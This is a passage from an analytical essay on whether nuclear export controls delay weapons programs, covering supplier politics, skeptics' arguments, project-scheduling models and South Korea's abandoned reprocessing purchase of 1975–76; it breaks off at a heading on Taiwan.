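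Fuhrmann finds this persuasive but incomplete. The treaty took effect in 1970 and may have changed expectations even among states outside it. That change overlaps so heavily with the 1976 dividing line that the two are hard to separate statistically. Julia Macdonald, also in the roundtable, makes the same point about the suppliers' group. The treaty, the suppliers' group and the sanctions laws all arrived within about seven years, so Miller and Gheorghe are to some extent attributing the same decline to different causes.

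Gheorghe assumes that states want nuclear weapons mainly for security and asks what happens once a government has decided to seek them. Yet by her count, the number of states seeking weapons or a weapons option fell after the early 1980s, and by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying to acquire such an option. A cartel makes the bomb harder to get, but it does not directly make a government want it less. Some governments probably gave up because they saw no way to succeed, while others had new leaders, firmer alliances or better relations with their neighbors. The trade figures do not show how many belong in each group.

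### Rivalry among the United States, Russia and China

In 2019 Gheorghe predicted that the return of great-power rivalry would weaken the cartel and sharply increase the number of nuclear states. Her example was Saudi Arabia, which had obtained a research reactor from Argentina, wanted power reactors and enrichment technology, and had offers or possible offers from China, France, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The United States preferred buyers to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, and Russia offered to own and operate the reactors it built abroad. China had not said whether it would set similar terms, so a buyer could use a Chinese bid to press the other two for concessions.

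An official told Hibbs that during the Cold War the superpowers had an understanding to "keep our politics out of the NSG", the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Hibbs found that from the late 1990s the large suppliers increasingly used the group to help their friends. Russia sold reactors to India. China announced two more reactors for Pakistan in 2010, claiming that an older agreement covered them, but did not produce the contract. The United States won India an exemption from the group's rules and then campaigned for India to join, but China blocked its membership.

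Relations among the three powers in 2025 and 2026 come closest to the top row of Gheorghe's table, where control of the market is weakest. The cartel could still survive, because the group decides by consensus and disagreements that block new rules also make it hard to repeal old ones. The disputed sales were also of reactors and fuel to two countries that already had nuclear weapons. Most officials Hibbs consulted in 2017 were confident that no member would knowingly supply a new weapons program.

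Rivals also have a reason to keep cooperating. Andrew Coe, in his roundtable review of Miller's book, argues that each superpower opposed the bomb even for its own friends because it expected the other to respond by arming its friends. Both would then lose influence and neither would gain an advantage. This reasoning holds even when rivalry is intense, and it may explain why nuclear cooperation continued through the hostile early 1980s, which Gheorghe has to count as a period of mild rivalry. It is less secure with three powers, since any one of them may decide to make an exception for a particular friend.

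In the near term, the damage is more likely to be gradual. Suppliers that distrust one another may share less intelligence about suspicious purchases and will find it harder to add new technology to the control lists. Sanctions may also lose force, because a government that can turn to China or Russia for trade, weapons and reactors has less to fear from Washington. Allies that still depend on the United States remain vulnerable to its threats, but if they come to doubt its protection, they also have more reason to want a bomb. A program begun in 2019 would probably still be years from a weapon, so it is too early to judge Gheorghe's forecast by counting new nuclear states. An earlier warning would be the sale of an enrichment or reprocessing plant, over the objections of other suppliers, to a country that has neither.

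## The view that controls achieve little or backfire

Closing the market for complete enrichment plants makes little difference to a government that can build its own. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser at the State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every government can now do so. He based this on the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries, and concluded that policy should focus less on controlling technology and more on addressing the reasons governments want nuclear weapons.

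### Kemp's history of centrifuge programs

Kemp also told this history in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski. In 1960 John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant would be simple to house and hard to detect. American delegations visited every centrifuge research program in the West, and all the programs agreed to classify their designs. But the United States had already published most of the basic information, and within a decade nine countries had successful programs.

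Kemp counts 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges. Seventeen started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control, and 14 developed these machines without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as manufacturing improved everywhere while the machine a weapons program needed stayed the same.

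He thinks other writers exaggerate the importance of smuggling. China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil all had centrifuge programs before they received foreign help, and he thinks they would almost certainly have succeeded without it. He even suspects that using a stolen design slowed Pakistan down. In his view, the remaining barrier is organizing a research program, which Libya and possibly Iraq were unable to do.

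The history is strong evidence that refusing to sell centrifuges cannot stop a competent government from getting them. It is weaker evidence about how often governments try and fail, because the 20 countries it covers all succeeded. Several of them, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, were advanced industrial economies, so Kemp is extrapolating when he applies the result to most developing countries. A government with a working prototype also still has much to do before it has a plant that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

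### Three separate claims

Skeptics often combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Controls no longer bind | Programs refused imports took no longer than similar programs that could buy freely |
| Controls do nothing about the reasons for wanting a weapon | Programs started and stopped as threats, alliances or leaders changed, whether or not imports were available |
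| Controls make matters worse by provoking self-reliance, secrecy or resentment | Programs grew, went underground or lasted longer because of a refusal, according to the government's own records or a comparison with similar states that suppliers did not refuse |

Any one of these can be true without the others. A refusal may cause resentment, for example, and still delay the weapon by many years.

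### Whether controls still bind

Kemp's evidence is mostly about this claim, but it shows only that controls fail to prevent centrifuge programs. He accepts that they cause some delay. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, explains in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp recognizes that controls force a government to develop the technology at home and spend time solving the problems that arise. According to *Expert*, a Nextgov news report on Kemp's article, he also considers controls useful against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb.

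The evidence from North Korea's missile program is similarly ambiguous. Salisbury describes the huge progress the program made despite one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history, which included an embargo on missile technology. This shows that the embargo was porous, but nobody knows how far the program would have got with free access to the market. Salisbury himself wants stronger action against the illicit trade.

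Buyers' behavior is harder to reconcile with Kemp's view. If a small team could build an adequate centrifuge in a year or two, governments had little reason to deal with smugglers, yet Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all did. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), summarizing a discussion with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on nuclear suppliers, observed that states pursuing nuclear weapons rarely develop programs on their own. Kemp could answer that the buyers chose badly, since many received incomplete designs for a machine that was needlessly difficult to make. But controls can still slow a government that chooses to buy a centrifuge it could have built.

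Buying also risks exposure. The centrifuge programs of Iran, Libya and North Korea all had links to the Khan network, and all became public between 2002 and 2004. At a Wilson Center event, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued that they went undetected for so long because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts thought centrifuges too complex for such countries. Investigators who take a purchase seriously may therefore find a program sooner. This advantage disappears if governments follow the simpler route Kemp describes, because they will then buy little that anyone can trace.

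### Motives, and the time needed to change them

The best evidence that motives matter comes from countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not, such as Italy and Sweden, which both developed centrifuges independently. Export controls cannot explain restraint in countries that already have the technology. Kemp thinks most such countries are satisfied with hedging, because they value their economic and security ties with the United States and its partners more than an arsenal. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, likewise attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to a political climate that the United States created.

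But countries of this kind mostly faced no threat serious enough to make them want a bomb, so they are weak evidence about a government that does want one and has not yet learned to make fissile material. Jenkins offers broader evidence, counting nine states that carried out, or were suspected of, secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He found that all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. He appears to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, later withdrew and tested a bomb.

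Supporters of delay already accept that motives matter, so the claim is an objection to controls only if suppliers neglect political remedies because they trust the controls, or spoil a settlement by insisting on technical limits. Jenkins raised the second possibility during the 2014 negotiations with Iran, which then had about 19,000 centrifuges. He asked whether the United States and the European Union needed a dramatic cut in the number operating if Iran could show convincingly that it had no interest in nuclear weapons. However, inspectors cannot verify intentions the way they can count centrifuges.

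Political persuasion has a mixed record too. In the introduction to his volume, Sokolski cites failed American attempts to talk Brazil, Iran and Pakistan out of making enriched uranium or separated plutonium. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the Obama administration tried to make some nuclear cooperation agreements conditional on a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted, but Washington had difficulty extending the arrangement to other countries.

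Even successful political work can take years. Kemp would like leaders who seek nuclear weapons to be "vilified, instead of worshipped", as he thinks users and builders of chemical weapons already are. He told MIT News that establishing such a norm would take time and a serious look at America's own arsenal. In the model from the second section, suppose a political effort has no effect for five years and then raises the chance that a weapons program ends in any given year from 5 to 10 percent. If the program needs 7 years to succeed, the effort raises the chance that it ends first from 30 to 37 percent. If denial has stretched the program to 17 years, the effort raises that chance from 58 to 78 percent. Skeptics who want to work on motives therefore have a reason to want the delay as well, unless the controls themselves strengthen those motives.

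### How controls could backfire

The best documented of the possible side effects is that countries seek self-reliance. Governments that feared the spread of plutonium had promoted reactors poorly suited to producing it for weapons. These reactors needed enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s a country could in practice buy only from a major nuclear power such as the United States or the Soviet Union. According to Kemp, Australia, Italy, Japan, Sweden and seven other countries started centrifuge programs at least nominally to free themselves from this dependence. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking new orders because it feared demand would exceed its capacity, which made self-sufficiency seem even more important. A policy meant to keep countries from making plutonium for weapons thus gave them a reason to explore uranium enrichment, which can also produce weapons material.

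The 1973 stoppage was a commercial decision, but it shows how a buyer may react to any unreliable supplier, including one that refuses sales for political reasons. India also concluded that it should depend on nobody. But most of the countries that learned to enrich uranium never built a bomb. To show that self-reliance made proliferation worse, skeptics would need cases in which a refusal led a government to build a weapon, or a larger arsenal, that it would not otherwise have built.

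In a law article, Muth (2025) argues that prohibitions force nuclear weapons research into secret and dangerous conditions, which puts civilians at risk. A hidden program is probably less safe than an open one. But governments have many reasons to hide a weapons program, including fear of attack and their own treaty commitments, so removing export controls would not necessarily bring the work into the open.

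Resentment can affect the countries meant to enforce controls as well as those refused goods. Since 2004, the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 has required all member states to maintain export controls. The United States also uses its own law to pursue smugglers abroad. Arnold and Salisbury (2019) found in *Going it Alone* that this enforcement can disrupt smuggling networks but gives other governments less incentive to carry out their duties under the resolution. This is a plausible drawback of American enforcement that a jointly run system could avoid.

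### Petrovics's evidence on coercion

Ariel Petrovics has tested statistically whether pressure backfires. In a presentation, Petrovics (2018) listed three immediate effects of nuclear sanctions. They reduce a government's capacity and raise the cost of its program, but they also signal hostility, which makes a bomb more attractive.

For her later paper, Petrovics combined 14 existing datasets to compare ten policies from 1945 to 2012. Each observation covers one country with a weapons program in one year. She recorded which policies the country faced, and whether its enrichment and reprocessing plants expanded, shrank or stayed the same the following year. This captures temporary changes that a study of final outcomes would miss, such as Iran's freeze in 2003 and its return to nuclear work in 2005. The raw frequencies for four of the policies are:

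| Policy | Plants expanded, without policy | Plants expanded, with policy | Plants shrank, without policy | Plants shrank, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 14% | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| Explicit military threats | 14% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| Military disputes | 10% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| Nuclear cooperation agreements | 14% | 15% | 5% | 12% |

These frequencies broadly fit her conclusion that coercion is more likely than lasting cooperation to backfire. However, the figures for threats come from only 26 country-years, and plants expanded in six of them. Even if threats had no effect, six or more such country-years would occur by chance about one time in six.

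In her main statistical model, which accounts for the other policies and the period, coercion has a more mixed record. Nuclear sanctions have no clear effect in either direction, and the estimate is so imprecise that they could roughly halve or double the odds of expansion. Military disputes nearly double the odds of expansion but almost triple the odds of a reduction. Nuclear cooperation agreements raise the odds of a reduction by about 80 percent. In an alternative model that compares each country only with itself over time, neither coercion nor nuclear cooperation has a clear effect. Petrovics attributes this to small samples, which is reasonable, but her conclusion therefore depends on comparing countries that may differ in other ways.

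Governments are also likely to impose sanctions on the programs that worry them most, so some of those programs would have expanded anyway. A plant that opens the year after sanctions begin was probably already under construction. The five countries that had nuclear weapons by 1964 account for almost half of the expansions listed in her appendix, and many of those expansions enlarged an existing arsenal or a civilian industry. Because she studies countries that already have programs, her results do not contradict Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions deters governments from starting one.

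The most serious limitation for the question of delay is the outcome she measures. If denial kept a government from finishing an enrichment plant for ten years, most of those years would count as "no change", just as they would if the policy had done nothing. Also, none of the ten policies is an export control. Refusing a license may seem less hostile than imposing sanctions, especially when a supplier applies the same rule to every buyer.

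Her finding about nuclear cooperation agreements is even a reason for suppliers to keep controls. These agreements often come with inspections, and a government has little reason to accept inspections if it can buy the same goods without them.

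## How much time denial adds to a weapons program

Supporters and critics of export controls disagree first about how long the controls delay a weapons program. Kemp found that small teams of engineers built a working centrifuge in one to two years, which suggests that refusing to sell one gains little time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought denial had held up whole programs until governments changed their minds. Both could be right about the same refusal, because the total delay to a program rarely equals the time it needs to replace the blocked item.

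### How one late task affects the whole project

Since the late 1950s, engineers have planned large projects with the critical-path method. They list every task, estimate how long each will take, and note which tasks must be finished before others can begin. Tasks that must follow one another form a chain. Several chains usually run side by side, and the longest, called the critical path, determines when the project can finish. A task on a shorter chain has slack, the amount of time it can run late without delaying the project.

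Take a program with two chains that start together. Chain A takes 5 years and chain B takes 3, so the program finishes in year 5 and chain B has 2 years of slack.

| Effect of denial | Chain A | Chain B | Program finishes | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 3 years | Year 5 | 0 |
| Holds up B by 1 year | 5 years | 4 years | Year 5 | 0 |
| Holds up B by 3 years | 5 years | 6 years | Year 6 | 1 |
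| Holds up A by 1 year | 6 years | 3 years | Year 6 | 1 |
| Holds up both by 3 years | 8 years | 6 years | Year 8 | 3 |

If denial holds up a task by d years and the task has s years of slack, the program is delayed by d − s years, or not at all if s is larger than d. In the bottom row, six years of holdups delay the program by only three because the holdups in the two chains happen at the same time. Adding up the replacement times of all the items a government could not buy will therefore overestimate the delay.

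The buyer can also change its plans. It might have two ways of making fissile material, one that would give it a weapon in five years and another that would take six. A refusal to sell would add four years to the faster method. If the refusal comes at the start, the buyer can switch methods and lose only one year. If it comes after two years of work that doesn't help with the other method, switching gives the buyer a weapon in year eight, three years late. Canceling a sale midway can therefore delay a program more than refusing it at the start, unless the buyer has already received what it needed.

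Uncertainty about how long tasks will take can make a holdup more valuable than the table suggests. In the table, holding up chain B by a year adds nothing. But if chain B has a one-in-four chance of taking 6 years instead of 3, the same holdup has a one-in-four chance of adding a full year, or three months on average. A refusal may therefore have been worth making even if it turned out not to delay the program. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, a mathematical study of how to delay a nuclear project, also treats task lengths as uncertain and uses the project's expected duration.

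### A model of a complete program

In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied the method to an imaginary country that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has its own uranium and builds its first few weapons in secret. They divided the work into about 200 tasks with 600 links between them and estimated that it would take 338 weeks, or six and a half years. With twice the money, labor and materials, it would take 260 weeks, or five years.

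They also asked how long the project would take if the country obtained its fissile material ready-made. It would still take 208 weeks, because much of the other work takes years and would normally be done while the country was producing the material. Skipping production, the hardest part of the project, would therefore save two and a half years out of six and a half. The remaining work can be slow even if, as the National Academies had said, a state with enough material would not find it too difficult.

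The sequel, *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), adds an opponent who can delay a limited number of tasks by embargo, sabotage or bombing. The builder sees which tasks are affected and then replans, spending more on some tasks or choosing a different enrichment method. When the opponent chose the best two tasks to delay, the project took 348 weeks instead of 260. If the builder never noticed the interference, it took 356 weeks, so replanning saved only eight.

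They repeated the calculation for different numbers of tasks, giving the builder a budget of $380 million:

| Tasks held up | Weeks to completion | Weeks added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 0 |
| 1 | 316 | 56 |
| 2 | 350 | 90 |
| 3 | 352 to 374 | 92 to 114 |
| 4 | 368 to 387 | 108 to 127 |

The bottom two rows give ranges because the computer stopped before finding the exact answer. The first holdup adds more than a year, but the third and fourth together add four to nine months. Money helps the builder only a little, since an extra $100 million saved about ten weeks with two tasks held up.

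Holding up a task off the critical path can delay a project more than holding up any one task on it. Military planners who saw the problem usually wanted to attack whichever task on the critical path would take longest to recover. In a small example from Brown and colleagues, however, holding up any one of those tasks delays the project by two weeks. A task off the path has two weeks of slack, but the opponent can hold it up for six, which delays the project by four.

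Brown, Carlyle and colleagues had already proved in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (2005) that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to find the best choice quickly when the project is large. There are about 65 million ways to choose four tasks out of 200, and the opponent must work out the builder's best reply to each one in order to judge it.

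Licensing officials have an even harder job because they do not know the program's schedule. This is an argument for long control lists, since a government that restricts many items does not have to guess which one the program is waiting for. But most refusals under a long list will probably add no time, and many will seem pointless to a critic who examines them one by one.

The increase from 260 to 348 weeks depends on how long Brown and colleagues assumed each holdup would last, so it is not an estimate of what export controls achieve. They call those assumptions modest. The delay could be longer under an embargo that lasted for decades, and it would be shorter if smugglers evaded the embargo within a month. In the model, the builder also plans well. Harney and colleagues point out that a government that plans poorly would take longer than they estimate, and many real programs have taken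 much longer.

### Why later programs took so long

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) reports that seven countries began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 and that all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that began later, three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's program was unresolved. Of the six failures, only Iraq had made much progress.

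Luck is unlikely to explain why all seven early programs succeeded. Sixteen of these programs had ended in success or failure, and ten had succeeded. If those ten successes had been distributed at random among the sixteen, all seven early programs would have succeeded only about one time in a hundred. The 17-year average is less certain because it comes from three programs, and six more years for any one of them would have raised it to 19. It also leaves out the failures, which have no completion date.

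The early average is close to the Naval Postgraduate School model's estimates for a well-run program. The later average is more than twice as long as the model's worst case, in which an opponent delays four tasks. A few interrupted purchases of the kind the model assumes cannot explain the difference.

Hymans accepts that non-proliferation efforts explain part of the slowdown and that the treaty system closed the easiest routes to a bomb. But he argues that the system became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers expanded their control lists and Western governments began to enforce them seriously. The slowdown had begun at least 20 years earlier.

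The timing is weaker evidence about the effect of restricting sales of complete plants. Suppliers had largely stopped selling reprocessing and enrichment plants by the end of the 1970s, so a program that began in 1972 and took 17 years faced a partly closed market for more than half of that time. Controls on parts came too late to have caused an early slowdown, but suppliers' restraint in selling plants could have prolonged it.

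Hymans puts most of the blame on management. A nuclear program needs many scientists and technicians to think for themselves and cooperate, and he argues that they do this only when their managers respect their professional judgment. Even Stalin's bomb project left Soviet physicists considerable autonomy. Most of the later programs belonged to developing countries whose rulers tried to motivate scientists with money and fear. Officials in such countries learned to avoid responsibility, and political leaders interfered in technical decisions. He thinks these programs achieved less the harder their leaders pushed.

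Iraq is his main example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the nuclear program. He set rival teams to repeat work that others had finished, and when progress stalled he ordered changes of technique that made earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how soon the first machine would run. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he promised one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

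Milhollin cited the same program as evidence that export controls worked, since Iraqi documents described designers' trouble getting equipment. The two accounts are compatible but differ over what Iraq lacked most in 1991. Hymans notes that inspectors found large, well-equipped secret facilities, and thinks a motivated professional team could probably have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years. If so, equipment was no longer Iraq's main obstacle.

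His explanation accounts for some differences between programs that wealth does not. China succeeded during and after a famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. France's program did well with only lukewarm political support, which is evidence against the idea that slow programs simply had half-hearted leaders. But he admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. This creates a risk of circular reasoning, because a historian who knows that a program failed will easily see bad management in its files.

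The two groups also differ in which governments chose to start programs. Miller found that after the late 1970s, mostly isolated governments began new programs because the threat of American sanctions deterred others. If isolated governments also tend to be badly run, the sanctions policy would have raised the average time to a bomb without slowing any particular program. This can explain only part of the difference, because some of the ten later programs began before the threat was credible.

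### Foreign help that slows a program

Hymans doubts that a program would go faster if it could buy what it wanted, as supporters of controls assume, because badly run states are hardly better at using foreign technology than at developing their own. Libya bought everything the Khan network offered and could not make it work. In his 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery argues that foreign technology can even slow a program down. Blueprints and machines do not come with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing the work. Imported designs also depend on materials, suppliers and engineers that the buyer may not have, and the governments most eager for foreign help are often the least able to use it.

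Montgomery tests this on the Khan network, where one would expect foreign help to have done the most good. Khan took the plans for Pakistan's centrifuge from Urenco, a European enrichment company that had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler machine and had to redo the rest of its enrichment planning to suit the new one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown machines.

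Taken literally, the comparison means that Pakistan might have saved four years without the stolen plans, so denial would have shortened its program. That is possible, but Pakistan might well have needed more than two years to develop a simpler machine, since several of the countries Kemp studied had far more industry. Developing a centrifuge is also only one part of a weapons program, so finishing it four years sooner would not necessarily have produced a bomb four years sooner.

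North Korea received centrifuge technology from Khan, chose a better design than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, which was ready first, so the help with enrichment did not bring that test forward. It probably did enlarge the arsenal later.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* used data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology and found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which seems to contradict Montgomery's conclusion. They disagree partly because Kroenig looks at whether a country gets the bomb, while Montgomery looks mostly at how quickly it makes use of what it receives. A country could lose years learning to run a difficult imported machine and still end up with a weapon it would never have built alone. Kroenig's result may also partly reflect suppliers choosing to help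 governments that looked likely to succeed.

Montgomery's evidence also gives little support for dropping controls. He thinks the spread of centrifuges turned out well for non-proliferation partly because controls made parts hard to buy, and partly because all the customers needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. Without controls, Pakistan's engineers could have bought from legitimate manufacturers, who might have supplied working machines, training and spare parts. It took them six years to use stolen plans under partial denial, and nobody knows how long it would have taken with a willing supplier.

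### Whether controls and bad management reinforce each other

Denial and bad management together could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A capable organization that cannot buy a part may redesign the machine or make the part itself, and may lose no time if the task has slack. But if engineers are afraid to report problems, an organization may discover the shortage late and order the wrong replacement. Montgomery describes one such interaction, noting that export controls can hinder a centrifuge program if the country has difficulty making parts at home.

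Iraq again offers some evidence. Bad management made its program more dependent on imports and its purchases easier to stop. Each time Kamel ordered a change of technique, the program presumably needed different equipment, which gave suppliers another chance to refuse. He also bought sensitive goods so blatantly that by the late 1980s even inattentive foreign officials had begun to notice.

Poor organization can also make denial less effective. If a program is failing because its scientists are exhausted and divided, imported equipment may stand idle, and refusing to sell more of it will add no delay. The organization's problems are then on the critical path, and purchases can arrive somewhat late without delaying the program. Denial should therefore cause the most delay when a program is competent enough to use what it buys but not to make it. It should matter less to a government that can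 build everything or barely anything.

An invented example shows what this does to attempts to divide the credit. The figures are the years a program needs to build its first weapon:

| | Can buy freely | Faces denial |
|---|---|---|
| Well managed | 7 | 8 |
| Badly managed | 12 | 17 |

Denial adds one year to the well-managed program and five to the badly managed one. The badly managed program with denial takes ten years longer than the well-managed program without it, which matches the difference between Hymans's two averages. Denial accounts for one of those ten years if it is counted first, and five if bad management is counted first. More historical research would not settle which figure to use, because four of the ten years occur only when denial and bad management are both present.

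Political leaders also change their minds, which complicates the timelines further. In *Nuclear Decisions*, a study of nine states, Koch (2023) argues that leaders repeatedly decide whether to speed a program up or turn it back, rather than steering a determined government straight to the bomb. In her account, international conditions in three successive eras either constrained leaders or left them freer to proceed. A 17-year program may therefore include years in which the government made little effort to build a weapon.

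Export controls might cause some of those idle years. A leader who learns that a plant is unavailable may shelve the whole program, delaying the weapon by much more than the time needed to build a substitute. But a leader may also lose interest for unrelated reasons, in which case the controls did not cause the delay. Montgomery thinks weak motivation kept several programs, including those of Sweden and Switzerland, from going beyond early exploration. Hymans believes that leaders usually lose interest because their programs are doing badly, rather than the reverse. Denial could be one reason a program does badly, so even if Hymans is right, export controls could still weaken a leader's commitment.

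### A range of years

For programs that eventually produced a weapon, the evidence is consistent with a delay of anywhere from zero to about ten years. The low end applies when the program could wait for the blocked item without falling behind, or when the government had a good alternative. Based on Kemp's figures for Pakistan, denial might even shorten a program. In the Naval Postgraduate School's model, holding up one to four tasks adds one to two and a half years to a well-run program. Ten years would be right only if denial caused the entire difference between Hymans's averages, which is very unlikely given his evidence on management.

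The delay could even exceed ten years. Kemp argues that manufacturing improved everywhere in the 1970s and 1980s, so later programs should have been faster than earlier ones if nothing else had changed. Denial may have canceled some of that gain as well as adding time. Programs that failed have no completion date, so the length of their delay is unknown.

A single average would hide these differences, and nobody has a reliable estimate of when any of the programs would have succeeded without denial. Most American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Measuring delay against those forecasts would count every year of forecasting error as delay caused by export controls.

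This uncertainty greatly affects the estimated value of denial. In the earlier calculation, with a 5 percent chance each year that the program ends, stretching it from 7 years to 17 made it 28 percentage points more likely to end without a weapon. If bad management and wavering leaders would have made it last 14 years anyway, denial adds only the last three years, and the gain falls to 7 percentage points.

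## South Korea and Taiwan: programs stopped under American pressure

South Korea and Taiwan both gave up their programs before they had a weapon. Declassified records show which purchases fell through, what the United States threatened, and when each government backed down.

### South Korea's search for a reprocessing plant

Early in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The country's ruler, General Park Chung-hee, had seen Washington react cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. The troop cut deepened his fear that the United States would abandon him if its wider interests required it, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr, 2017). Park then began a secret weapons program, the 890 Project.

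*South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes a two-stage plan to obtain plutonium for the program. South Korea would first buy heavy-water power reactors from Canada, along with a research reactor that made it easier to produce weapons-grade plutonium. It would then buy reprocessing technology from the French company Saint-Gobain. American reactors were less useful because a 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing their fuel without US consent.

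Before turning to France, South Korean officials approached two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing in January 1972, but opposition from Washington ended the effort, according to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), a study based partly on South Korean archives. Talks with France began that May and led to a memorandum of understanding in October 1974 and a contract for a plant in April 1975.

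By then the Americans had noticed the program. A November 1974 report for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977. It estimated that South Korea could have them by 1980 if it violated safeguards. Two months later an interagency study estimated, more vaguely, that South Korea could have them within ten years. American officials calculated that the French plant, running continuously, could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

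The reprocessing plant would have had almost nothing to process at first. South Korea's first power reactor did not start up until 1977, and its first Canadian one did not start up until the early 1980s. The plant could therefore probably have opened a little late, perhaps even by a year or two, without delaying the weapon.

### The pressure of 1975

Canada acted first. After India's 1974 test, it ended talks on the research reactor at Washington's request and made the sale of power reactors conditional on South Korea's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Park ratified the treaty in April 1975. Canada also negotiated a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from its reactors, and that summer Seoul accepted that the United States had the same right over fuel from American reactors. Together, the vetoes covered nearly all the spent fuel South Korea could expect to have. A government willing to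 break its treaty commitments could have ignored them, but it would still have needed a reprocessing plant.

France was harder to persuade. One of its senior nuclear officials told the Americans that reprocessing sales made little money and that France would not object if Seoul canceled, provided the company recovered its costs. But France did not want to cancel the contract itself. Choi and Lee attribute this to a split within the French government. The atomic energy commission wanted to export, while President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers. He also feared a revolt by the nationalists in his government if he canceled a contract on American orders. He therefore delayed his approval and asked President Ford to make the South Koreans withdraw.

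To avoid looking like a commercial rival, the State Department explained in a telegram that the United States was not trying to shut French companies out of South Korea's market for reactors and fuel fabrication. This assurance addressed the fear Gheorghe describes of losing business to rivals.

In September and October 1975, South Korean ministers told the American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, that the plant was for study and that they could not cancel it. They asked why Japan could buy a much larger plant from France without American objections. Sneider answered that Japan did not sit on a military front line, which did little to ease their resentment.

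In November two State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), proposed a tougher approach in *Korean Reprocessing*. Sneider would warn that going ahead with the plant would cost South Korea $249 million in American credits for its second power reactor and could seriously damage future nuclear cooperation. The proposal ruled out cutting off fuel already under contract or threatening the security relationship, but American diplomats were still to say that cancellation was of key importance to "our overall bilateral relationship". South Korea had some 40,000 American soldiers on its territory, so its government would almost certainly have understood that the security relationship was also at stake.

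If Park would not cancel, Habib and Lord favored an unconditional five-year moratorium, which would let him back down without losing face and give Washington time to weaken his interest in a bomb. One State Department bureau objected that South Korea would expect to proceed without restrictions after the five years.

Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December. On 10 December, Sneider reported warning the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications", according to a cable summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive. That same week, a South Korean nuclear official met the French contractor in Japan and learned that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted the plant was for peaceful purposes. South Korea canceled the contract in January 1976. Kissinger and his Canadian counterpart agreed that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History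 News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

### What continued after the cancellation

The loss of the plant stopped the weapons program more slowly than Kissinger thought it would. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reported on newly public South Korean foreign ministry papers that date the end of the plan to early 1976. A 1978 CIA assessment puts it later, and Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, use that assessment to show that Park suspended the program only in December 1976, eleven months after he lost the plant.

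Jimmy Carter revived South Korea's original motive for its weapons program when he took office in 1977 determined to reduce US forces there. Both Park and Carter's own advisers resisted the plan (History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*), and Carter withdrew only a few thousand troops. Carrying out the whole plan would have tested whether South Korea would keep the program halted without the US protection that had helped secure the halt in 1976.

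Some nuclear research continued after Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in 1979. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had conducted two undeclared experiments, separating less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriching a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. These quantities were thousands of times too small for a weapon. The experiments are evidence that South Korea retained some nuclear skills, but not that it continued the weapons program.

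### Taiwan's repeated halts

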